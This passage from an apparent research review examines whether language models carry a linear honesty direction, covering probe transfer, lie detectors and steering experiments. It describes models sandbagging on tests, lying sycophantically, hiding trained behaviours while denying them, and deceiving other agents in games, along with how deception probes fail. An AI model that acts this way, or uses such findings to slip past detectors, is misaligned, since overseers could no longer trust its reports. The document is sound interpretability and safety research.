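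The two-direction formula accounts for this fairly well. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was declining. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

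The product τp also suggests what the early direction tracks, because it equals the truth value of the sentence with "not" removed. "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so τp is −1, the same as for "Paris is in Australia". Early layers may represent whether Paris and Australia belong together, and later layers may then apply the negation. If so, the early direction could be a real variable that tracks this association and has been mislabeled.

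A variable can be real even if its direction changes between layers, because a layer can read a value along one direction and write the updated value along another. The test at each layer is whether later layers read the direction found there.

Truth also became decodable in later layers, and less clearly, when checking a statement took several steps. Directions for simple facts appeared in early layers and directions for arithmetic much later. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted to these statements had an AUROC of 0.82 on them, while a probe fitted to versions with only two cities scored 0.57. In arithmetic, a probe fitted to equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the model itself could classify these statements correctly,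 so a weak direction may mean only that the model hadn't computed the answer.

The directions also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those fitted without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. A nonsense opening, "Green table running bright", also changed the direction, but by less. Adding the question helped some probes transfer. Those fitted to two-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts with the question, but transferred weakly without it. This may be because the question makes the model compute an answer in advance. It would then compute "Yes" for every statement it treats as true, whatever the topic, and the probes could be detecting that answer.

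### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues made a broader comparison, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also built two sets of what they classed as lies.

To elicit sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions to find its normal answers. They then asked each question again, describing the user, for example as a mathematician with a PhD, and stating which answer the user favoured. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they kept the question and biography the same but had the user favour the model's original answer.

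For expectation-inverted lies, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and used true and false statements from an existing dataset as its replies. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones.

Probes fitted to any of the five truth types transferred well to the others. A probe fitted to definitional truths, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets, and a probe fitted to the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. A single probe fitted to all the data still performed well on every set.

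The score of 0.28 is partly due to the labels. A probe that detected plain truth in the expectation-inverted set would learn it with the sign reversed, and would then misclassify ordinary statements. The set's true statements are also doubtful examples of lies, since a model that says what it believes is honest in the strict sense. The set is more useful for separating truth from the user's expectation, which can't be told apart when the user asks for a fact.

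The sycophantic set is closer to ordinary dishonesty, because the model gave a different answer when no one was trying to influence it. Even here, a changed answer isn't always a lie, since an expert's opinion is some evidence and the model may have revised its judgement.

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants. Probes fitted to four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar loss of alignment, but only when the probes had a heavier penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though it could equally be a side effect of the training that made them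 more sycophantic.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues instead that transfer is weak because trained probes fit features specific to each task as well as those the tasks share, while a difference of means captures only the shared features. The experiments ranked attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, by their importance for sycophancy and by their contribution to a difference-of-means truth direction. In the twelve models tested, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. This overlap makes completely separate mechanisms less likely, but it doesn't establish a shared variable, because one head can carry several kinds of information.

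### How similar two directions are

Researchers often compare directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ying and colleagues found this a poor guide to transfer, because it treats all dimensions equally. Their activations had 8,192 entries, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 dimensions. They used a version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, known as the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

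cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the expression is their correlation.

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with variances 100 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But almost all the variation in their scores comes from the first entry, which they weight equally, so their weighted cosine is 0.995. They are practically interchangeable as probes but might not be for steering, since they push the second entry in opposite directions.

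Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly expected, because the probe fitted to the test domain is nearly perfect there, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. The weighted cosine explains transfer in terms of the geometry of the model's activations, but it doesn't show why they have that geometry. It does show that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence for separate variables.

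This weakens part of the case made in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). They fitted probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, mainly using Qwen 2.5 7B. Most pairs of directions had an ordinary cosine below 0.5, which they describe as near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Probes restricted to a few entries also relied on largely different entries, with most pairs sharing less than 15%. That is weak evidence too, since a single entry need not mean anything.

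*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports smaller cosines between directions for correct answers on three tasks in five models. None was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so even 0.17 could reflect a shared component. However, directions fitted to real activations can also be similar for reasons unrelated to truth.

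The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues found are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how one measures angles. Probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but did poorly between those and questions about biology or mathematics. However, a wrong answer is usually an honest mistake, so these results count against a universal direction for correctness and bear on honesty only indirectly.

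### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues think general and domain-specific truth directions coexist, and they tried to isolate both by removing directions in stages. They fitted a probe to all the domains together, deleted its direction from the activations, and fitted another probe to what was left. Repeating this gave five general directions at right angles to one another. The first was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. They then removed directions shared by only some domains and fitted a separate probe to each domain. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others.

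In another test, they erased all linearly decodable information about one truth type and fitted new probes for the remaining types. Each probe was still perfect on its own type but now transferred to only some of the others. This suggests that some groups of types share directions that the rest don't.

The result is partly a product of the removal procedure, because once the shared directions are gone, whatever still predicts truth is likely to be domain-specific. It shows that the activations contain domain-specific information, but not that the model keeps this information separate. The procedure also doesn't identify a single general direction, since each of the five directions worked across domains.

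To find out which directions affect the output, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question they took the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering towards truth along the specific directions raised this difference by an average of 0.05, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one rose by about 5% with the specific directions and fell by about 7% with the general one. The specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general one made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

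These effects are small, and comparing them with the effects of random directions of the same length would help show how meaningful they are. They were largest where the model already favoured the correct answer, so steering mostly changed its confidence. The test may also have disadvantaged the general direction, because all the questions were factual while the data used to find that direction included sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A fairer test would include questions where users press for a wrong answer.

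### From many directions to no variable

Someone who thinks honesty directions are artifacts could argue from these findings as follows:

1. If a model has an honesty variable, it represents that variable along one direction, whatever the topic, layer or prompt.
2. If it does, a direction fitted to one kind of example will separate honest from dishonest responses of other kinds.
3. Fitted directions often fail to do so.
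4. Therefore, the model has no honesty variable, and the fitted directions are artifacts of their data.

Premise 2 is false as it stands, because a truth probe fitted to affirmative statements fails on negated ones even when a direction that works for both exists. Ying and colleagues make the same point about transfer between domains, where a failure may mean only that the fitting data didn't pick out the general direction.

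Premise 1 is also stronger than it needs to be. A model could use a variable that takes up several dimensions. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) found multi-dimensional cones for truth in several families of models. A cone is the set of directions made by mixing a few basic ones with non-negative weights. Interventions based on these cones reliably flipped the models' answers to factual statements and left unrelated behaviour intact. A model might also have several narrower variables, for example one for facts it recalls and another for giving in to a user. Each could be real, but it would be a mistake to call any of them honesty in general. A representation of belief is more useful to researchers if it is uniform across subjects, but a variable can be real without being uniform.

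However, successful joint training doesn't show that a general variable exists either. Suppose true and false statements differ only in the first entry of the activation, which is +1 or −1, and honest and sycophantic replies differ only in the second. The direction (1, 0) works for statements and is at chance on sycophancy, and (0, 1) does the reverse. A probe fitted to both could find (0.71, 0.71), which separates both sets perfectly. It would look general but only be a mixture of two unrelated directions. Ying and colleagues suggest this may be why their general direction was good for detection but bad for steering.

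Testing on a kind of example left out of the fitting can help distinguish these cases. If a third kind of lie showed up only in a third entry, the mixture would do no better than chance on it, while a direction shared by all lies would still work. Azizian and colleagues ran such tests on correct and incorrect answers. Probes fitted to six question sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted to it, and so did the best weighted combination of six separate probes, one per set. A single probe fitted to all seven sets worked about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, as expected of a mixture.

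For simple statements, however, there is a reasonable case for a shared truth direction. Bürger and colleagues' general direction worked on topics left out of the fitting, and Ying and colleagues' probes transferred between types of truth without joint training. There is much less evidence for a direction that covers every kind of lie.

### Why training might produce a truth variable

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that marking statements as true or false helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, for instance, a model can predict the next claim better by giving falsehoods a higher probability.

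They tested whether this incentive is enough, using small transformers and artificial sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as a country and its capital. With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reduces the loss on the last attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

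The entropy of the true/false label is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. A one-layer model still learned to separate true from false sequences at 99%. It memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500 batches, truth abruptly became linearly decodable, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident in the correct attribute after seeing a false one. This encoding did not appear when every training sequence was true.

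The model retrieves the attribute it has memorized for the subject and subtracts the attribute given in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalization step then rescales the vectors to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this clustering in real text. In a set of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that truthfully denies two events also counts.

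Their experiments on Llama-3-8B are more direct. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, instead of two true ones, made the correct ending about 4.6 times less likely. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to make the correct ending more likely again. These results are consistent with a variable that tracks how reliable the text has been so far. That isn't the same as honesty, since a model could use such a variable to continue a liar's speech convincingly. In the artificial data, "true" means only what the training text usually pairs with a subject, so a common misconception would count as true.

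When Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on English sentences, they used one type of fact at a time, such as where people work, and didn't test whether the direction for one type worked on another. If real texts mix types of fact, a shared variable would help a model, because a false statement about a capital would predict a false statement about someone's nationality in the same text. But a model could get the same benefit from several separate variables if later layers combined them.

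## What success at lie detection shows

If a model has a general honesty variable, a direction fitted to simple examples might also detect quite different kinds of lies. Some probes have done this very accurately, and a realist can cite their success as evidence that the variable exists.

### The argument from prediction

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A probe fitted to simple examples gives lower honesty scores to a new set of suspect replies than to honest ones.
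2. The suspect replies are lies, and not lines in a role-play or trained reflexes.
3. When the model gives these replies, it believes otherwise.
4. No other cue shared by the simple examples and the new replies explains the scores.
5. The best remaining explanation is that the direction tracks something the model computes whenever it lies.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a detector can work beyond its training data only if the cases have something consistent in common, and that a model's lies might not. In their extreme example, a model is an enormous table of stored replies, some of which would deceive people. A classifier trained on some of the deceptive replies would get no help from how the table stores them in finding the rest. More realistically, a chess program may often play a certain kind of attack because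 its search keeps finding good moves of that kind, even though it has no internal feature for the attack. A language model might likewise lie for different reasons on different occasions. If one probe caught many kinds of lie, that would count against this possibility.

### Probes that caught unfamiliar deception

The strongest evidence comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied Llama-3.3-70B. They trained their probe on data like Zou and colleagues', in which the model is instructed to be honest or dishonest and the statement that follows is cut short, and tested it on much longer scenarios. In one, the model plays a stock-trading agent that acts on an inside tip, against company policy, and then must tell its manager whether it had inside information. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities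 (sandbagging). AUROCs on the test sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. According to *SynthDeception* (2026), a post by the research organization FAR.AI, probes trained on its much larger deception dataset can detect deception and sabotage better than leading AI monitors that see only an agent's actions.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although a reply is classified by the average score of its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which remain evidence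 for the realist view.

### Whether the replies are lies

Smith and colleagues doubt that many of the test cases are strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs is thinking about what the opponent will believe. A dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden may only have learned a routine. One test is whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

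This objection matters less for honesty than for strategic deception, because a model can say something it doesn't believe without having a plan. But a model can also produce a false statement by reflex, with no belief involved, and then a probe would have no dishonesty to detect.

Role-play is a bigger problem, because an author who writes a character's false statement isn't lying to anyone. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must tell the US president whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent snapping to attention and then assured the president that everything was secure. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts from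 real applications. The question itself may have prompted that answer, so this is only weak evidence that the model was treating the scene as fiction when it replied.

The same doubt applies to the insider-trading test, where the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe may have transferred from one deceptive character to another. The realist can fairly reply that the scenario lets Alpha lie without telling it to, so the probe isn't merely detecting an instruction to be dishonest. But this doesn't show that the model was lying to anyone outside the story.

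Some apparent lies are hardly concealed. In another test, users asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them build a bioweapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then wrote that this was meant to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong answer seems to have been a way to refuse within the required format.

### Whether the model believes otherwise

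Researchers usually infer a model's belief by asking the same question in a neutral setting. If the answer changes under pressure, they label the new answer a lie. This assumes the belief stays the same, but a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. A researcher who compared "I am Qwen" with what Gemini normally says about itself would label it a lie, although Gemini may have been giving its best answer based on the prompt.

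In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the model may have no belief about how it reached its answer. They showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it from the content of the question without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, the model is inventing a plausible reason rather than lying, as it appears to be.

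These problems can affect many labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues audited a dataset that counts an answer as a lie if Llama 3.3 70B gets a question right in harmless settings and wrong when the user announces a harmful purpose. An AI reviewer disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. The reviewer could be wrong too, but some of the "lies" may have been correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the key.

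### Whether another cue explains the score

A lie detector can do well by learning something other than honesty that differs between the honest and dishonest replies. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, trained detectors for sandbagging on text instead of activations. The detectors learned to recognize which model was writing, so they caught 89% of cases in tests that mixed text from different models but only 2% when all the text came from the same model.

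Activation probes also seem to rely on narrow cues. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* reports that a probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original instructions had an AUROC of only 0.374 on the part of MASK that tests known facts. EleutherAI, a research group, found that each of the five linear probes it tested ranked lies and honest replies the wrong way round on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A direction that measured honesty in general shouldn't do this if the labels are right, though the doubts about labels apply to these failures as much as to the successes.

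Hopkins and colleagues tested how lie detection transfers between types of lies. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the rest. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so this isn't a test of a linear direction. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to handle text-based images also worked on deliberate underperformance at chess, which also involves pretending to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Transfer followed surface similarity, as expected if each detector had learned the typical form of a lie. Probes transfer between types of truth in a similarly uneven way.

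### The AI Security Institute's test

Cooney and colleagues tried to address the problem of belief directly by using model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault so that others can study it. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned to produce the sentence without any relevant belief.

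Their survey of seven families of openly available model organisms found little evidence that the models had the necessary beliefs. For three families, the developers had checked only that the behaviour occurred. For another three, they had offered some evidence of belief, but the models could still have learned a conditioned response. The strongest evidence came from a family trained to act on a fixed belief about the user's gender while denying that they knew it. Even in that family, a model trained to treat users as female assumed they were male 23% of the time on new tasks.

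Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they reply. Some secretly underperform on mathematics questions asked in English, some invent citations, and others assume the user is a woman or a man. To make each one, they described the hidden behaviour in a prompt, collected responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model tidy them up, and trained the original model on the results without the prompt. The finished model discusses the hidden behaviour in its reasoning but denies it in its reply.

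The researchers verified the beliefs in two ways. They discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and they gave some of the models new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending is different if the speaker is a woman. Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such cases if they were based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% if they were based on Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. These tests covered only six of the 13 models, so the evidence for the other seven is mainly their written reasoning. That reasoning was part of the training data, so it may be a learned habit too.

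Cooney and colleagues built a set of prompted lies from trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked each question again under a prompt that encouraged honesty and one that encouraged lying. They tested four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that a more capable model always gave a better result. Cooney and colleagues take this as some evidence that information about honesty becomes more accessible as models improve. But the prompt also differs between lies and honest answers, so the detectors may do better because more capable models represent the prompt more clearly.

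Detection got much worse on the trained models. The table gives the median balanced accuracy for three of the detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
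| Probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that judges the written reasoning and the reply, still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that this is partly a product of their method, because they selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. This problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires some way of detecting the lie, and the proven cases will tend to be the ones that suit that way of detecting it.

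The probes still carry some information, since their AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance. Much of the fall in balanced accuracy must therefore come from thresholds that were set on ordinary chat and don't suit these replies. Cooney and colleagues fitted the probes separately for each trained model, so training can't have caused the drop by moving the direction.

Another test separates the effect of training from the effect of the lie's topic. Cooney and colleagues used a prompt, without training, to make a model conceal its belief about the user's gender. The probe built with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, which is chance. Its AUROC was 0.68, so it detected some signal, but much less than for the other prompted lies. The "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this test, so its poorer result on the trained models is probably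 due to the training. The trained denials may involve less of whatever accompanies prompted lies, or they may be more reflexive than the written reasoning suggests.

### Why prediction can't establish use

Accurate prediction on new examples shows that the activations contain information about whatever separates the two groups of replies. If the groups really are lies and honest replies, and no other cue consistently separates them, success on many kinds of lie is also evidence that the information is general. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results give this some support, but the failures on MASK and on the trained models suggest that their direction detects only some kinds of deception.

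Even a perfect detector would not show whether the model uses the direction. Smith and colleagues point out that a feature that is active whenever a model lies could be a cause or a by-product of the lie. Similarly, questioning a suspect sometimes works because people tend to be stressed when they lie, although nobody needs stress to lie.

More test data can't show whether a model uses the direction that a probe reads. Suppose model A stores the same honesty value along two perpendicular directions, *v* and *u*, and its later layers read only *v*. Model B has identical early layers, but its later layers read *u* in exactly the same way. Because the two values are always equal, both models give the same replies to every prompt, and a probe along *v* gives those replies the same scores in both, even though only model A uses *v*. To detect this difference, a researcher would have to change the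 value along *v* without changing *u*, which could alter model A's replies but not model B's.

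## What adding the direction shows

Steering changes the model's value along a direction while the prompt stays the same, so it might provide the evidence of use that probe scores can't. A realist can use steering results in the following argument:

1. Adding the direction makes a model's replies more honest, and subtracting it makes them less honest.
2. It changes honesty and little else.
3. The amount added keeps the activation within the range that the model reaches unaided.
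4. Adding other directions of equal length doesn't have the same effect.
5. Therefore, the model's own honesty depends on its value along this direction.

The four premises have to be true of the same direction at the same strength. If only a large push makes replies honest and only a small one stays within the normal range, the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Whether replies become more honest

In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, one of the first methods for steering a model to be more truthful. As Bajwa and Poesio describe it, the method fits a probe to each attention head, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a direction to those heads' outputs as the model writes. Li and colleagues compared directions from logistic regression, the difference of means and Contrast-Consistent Search. The difference of means steered best by a wide margin,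 so the probes were more useful for choosing where to intervene than what to add. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark found large effects in the residual stream, but their models were labelling statements as TRUE or FALSE, so those effects concern how a model judges a statement, which it can do correctly and still lie.

Herbster and colleagues tested honesty more directly. In each of their 50 fitting scenarios, a system prompt tells the model that it made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in the closing instruction, which is to report truthfully in one and to deflect in the other.

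They compared the usual method, which adds the same vector to every token, with two methods that change only tokens on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary, *m*. The first moves these tokens to a target value *s*:

h′ = h + (s − h · v)v, if h · v < m

The target is the average value of honest responses plus α standard deviations. The second method reflects the token across the boundary, and overshoots if α is above 1:

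h′ = h + 2α(m − h · v)v, if h · v < m

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the boundary is at 2, the honest mean is at 3, and the activation (1.5, 2) falls on the dishonest side. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and α is 2, the target method moves the activation to (4, 2). The mirror method with α = 1 moves it to (2.5, 2). Neither method would change an activation at (2.4, 2).

Herbster and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 112 new scenarios, with another language model grading honesty from 0 to 100. The average was 93 under the honest instruction and 24 under the dishonest one. With the dishonest instruction still in place, steering raised it to 75 with the uniform method, 77 with the target method and 62 with the mirror method. The same direction also worked in quite different settings:

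| Setting | Measure | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, the benchmark of honesty under pressure | honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to crewmates | crewmates' win rate | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| MASK, after fine-tuning on risky financial data | honesty score | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In a fourth setting, AuditBench, an investigator tries to find a behaviour that a model learned through fine-tuning and doesn't disclose when asked. The investigator found the behaviour in about 80 to 90% of cases using this direction, compared with about 40% using the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool.

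These results support the first premise well, although some of the measures are indirect. In Among Us, only the impostors were steered, and they can lose by playing badly as well as by being honest. A similar explanation is less likely for the AuditBench result, because the investigator has to identify the actual hidden behaviour, which random confessions wouldn't help with.

Whether steering seems to work can depend on how its effect is measured. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B towards deception and ran two tests. In the first, the model read a transcript and answered whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. Steering the transcript's activations moved the answer towards "yes". On role-play scenarios unlike the fitting data, steering with the difference of means at the highest strength closed 35% of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. In the second test, the model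 wrote its own replies under steering, and another model rated how deceptive they were from 1 to 10. On the same scenarios, the average rating stayed within 1.3 points of the unsteered average of 6.7. Each average covered only 24 replies, so the test could have missed a small effect. Still, a direction can change what a model recognizes as deception without much changing how deceptive its own replies are.

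### Whether only honesty changes

Researchers usually control for the second premise by checking that steered text is still coherent and that the model can still do other tasks. At the strengths Herbster and colleagues chose, coherence fell only from about 95 to between 87 and 89 out of 100. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three of their capability benchmarks, while the mirror method preserved scores best. The target method preserved them on Qwen3.6-27B but not on Llama, where activations from ordinary tasks lay near or below the boundary, so the method treated those activations as dishonest and moved them. This suggests a low value along the direction doesn't always indicate dishonesty.

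Coherence checks can show that a model still writes fluently after the direction is added, but not that its honesty has changed. In the scenarios used to fit the direction, the honest reply admits a mistake and the dishonest one hides it, so a direction for volunteering information would separate them equally well. Volunteering information and being honest often go together, but a model can stay silent about a mistake without saying anything it believes is false.

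A later experiment with the same researchers' direction illustrates the difference. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game in which four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share, and the fourth is a "death room," where an agent loses a point. Only one agent is given the death room's location. Its prompt describes this information as private and includes an instruction to maximize its score, but none to deceive anyone.

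Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent in 49 games per condition. Without steering, it acted deceptively in 42 of them. In 29 of these it kept quiet or endorsed a plan that sent another agent to the death room, and in 13 it proposed the death room to someone else. None of the 42 was classified as a false statement about a room or about what the agent knew. With the strongest steering, the agent named the death room in 45 games and also steered someone towards it in the other four. Steering therefore mainly replaced silence and misleading proposals with disclosure. That is a large gain in honesty under Casey and colleagues' broad definition of deception, but weaker evidence about lying in the strict sense, because the unsteered model rarely needed to lie.

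Steering also changed other behaviour. The unsteered agent never opened with a plan for the group, but the most strongly steered agent did in about 90% of games. These plans could be a consequence of disclosing, since a model that Casey and colleagues tested after separate honesty training also opened with a plan in 80% of games.

Herbster and colleagues' scenarios all contain a real mistake, so they can't show whether the direction represents honesty or a tendency to admit mistakes. A better control would include scenarios in which the model has nothing to admit. If adding the direction produced false confessions there, that would suggest it represents a tendency to admit mistakes rather than honesty.

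Adding the direction may also weaken the model's representation of the instruction to deflect. Herbster and colleagues' honesty scores of 75 and 77 came from steering every token, including those of the prompt. When they steered only the tokens of the reply, the uniform method reached 38 and the target method 42, not far above the unsteered score of 24. Most of the gain therefore depended on steering the prompt, which contained the instruction. A weakened instruction can't be the whole explanation, because Four Bridges has no instruction to deceive, but it is consistent with how the direction was fitted, which used the instruction as the label.

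### Whether the model reaches such values unaided

The third premise is needed because a network can respond in unusual ways to activations it never normally produces. The control is to measure the model's values along the direction on ordinary inputs and compare them with the values that steering creates. Casey and colleagues give enough figures to do this. At the layer they steered, honest responses in the fitting data had an average value of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.55, and dishonest ones averaged −2.8. The target method set each dishonest-looking token to the following values:

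| Strength, α | Value set by steering | Deceptive games | Games with consistent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | none | 86% | 2% |
| 0 | 2.6 | 67% | 6% |
| 12 | 9.2 | 35% | 39% |
| 24 | 15.8 | 4% | 67% |
| 36 | 22.4 | 0% | 92% |

This is a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with the amount added. The shift from deception to disclosure is steady, which would be unlikely if adding the direction merely disrupted the model. However, most of the effect occurs at values far above those seen in honest responses.

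The standard deviation of 0.55 somewhat understates the normal range, because it was calculated from averages over whole responses, and single tokens vary more. In a separate check on about 2,400 tokens, honest tokens averaged 1.02 and dishonest ones −1.91, a difference of 1.49 standard deviations, so one standard deviation for single tokens is about 2. By that measure, the strongest setting still puts tokens about 11 standard deviations above the honest average.

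The row for α = 0 is the fairest test of the third premise, because dishonest-looking tokens there get the average value of an honest response. Deception fell by 18 percentage points, a little over two standard errors with 49 games per condition, while consistent disclosure rose from one game to three. This is some evidence that ordinary values matter. But if the value along the direction determined whether the model was honest, the effect should have been much larger. A realist could reply that the model stores the same information elsewhere, so later layers partly undo a small change. That is possible, but then the model's honesty wouldn't depend on this direction alone.

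Large pushes could also make the model repeat itself. The games capped the agent's private notes at 300 characters. When Casey and colleagues replayed a recorded game without the cap, the most strongly steered model repeated a four-sentence block for 976 tokens, and the block recurred in 14 consecutive turns. *Four Bridges* does not compare the direction with random ones, so it is unknown how much an equally large push in another direction would have changed the agent's behaviour.

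Part of the difficulty is that different inputs need different amounts of steering. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) argues that a fixed strength steers some inputs too much and others too little, so it adjusts the strength for each input to keep the text plausible. The target and mirror methods also adjust to each token, but a high α can still push tokens out of the normal range.

An experiment on "synthetic dishonesty" shows what happens when a direction is added at the wrong scale. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.9997. Zolfaghari then added the direction between the two sets of activations to the copies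 trained on correct answers. Adding a small fixed amount had negligible or inconsistent effects, so the main test added vectors one or two times as long as a typical activation.

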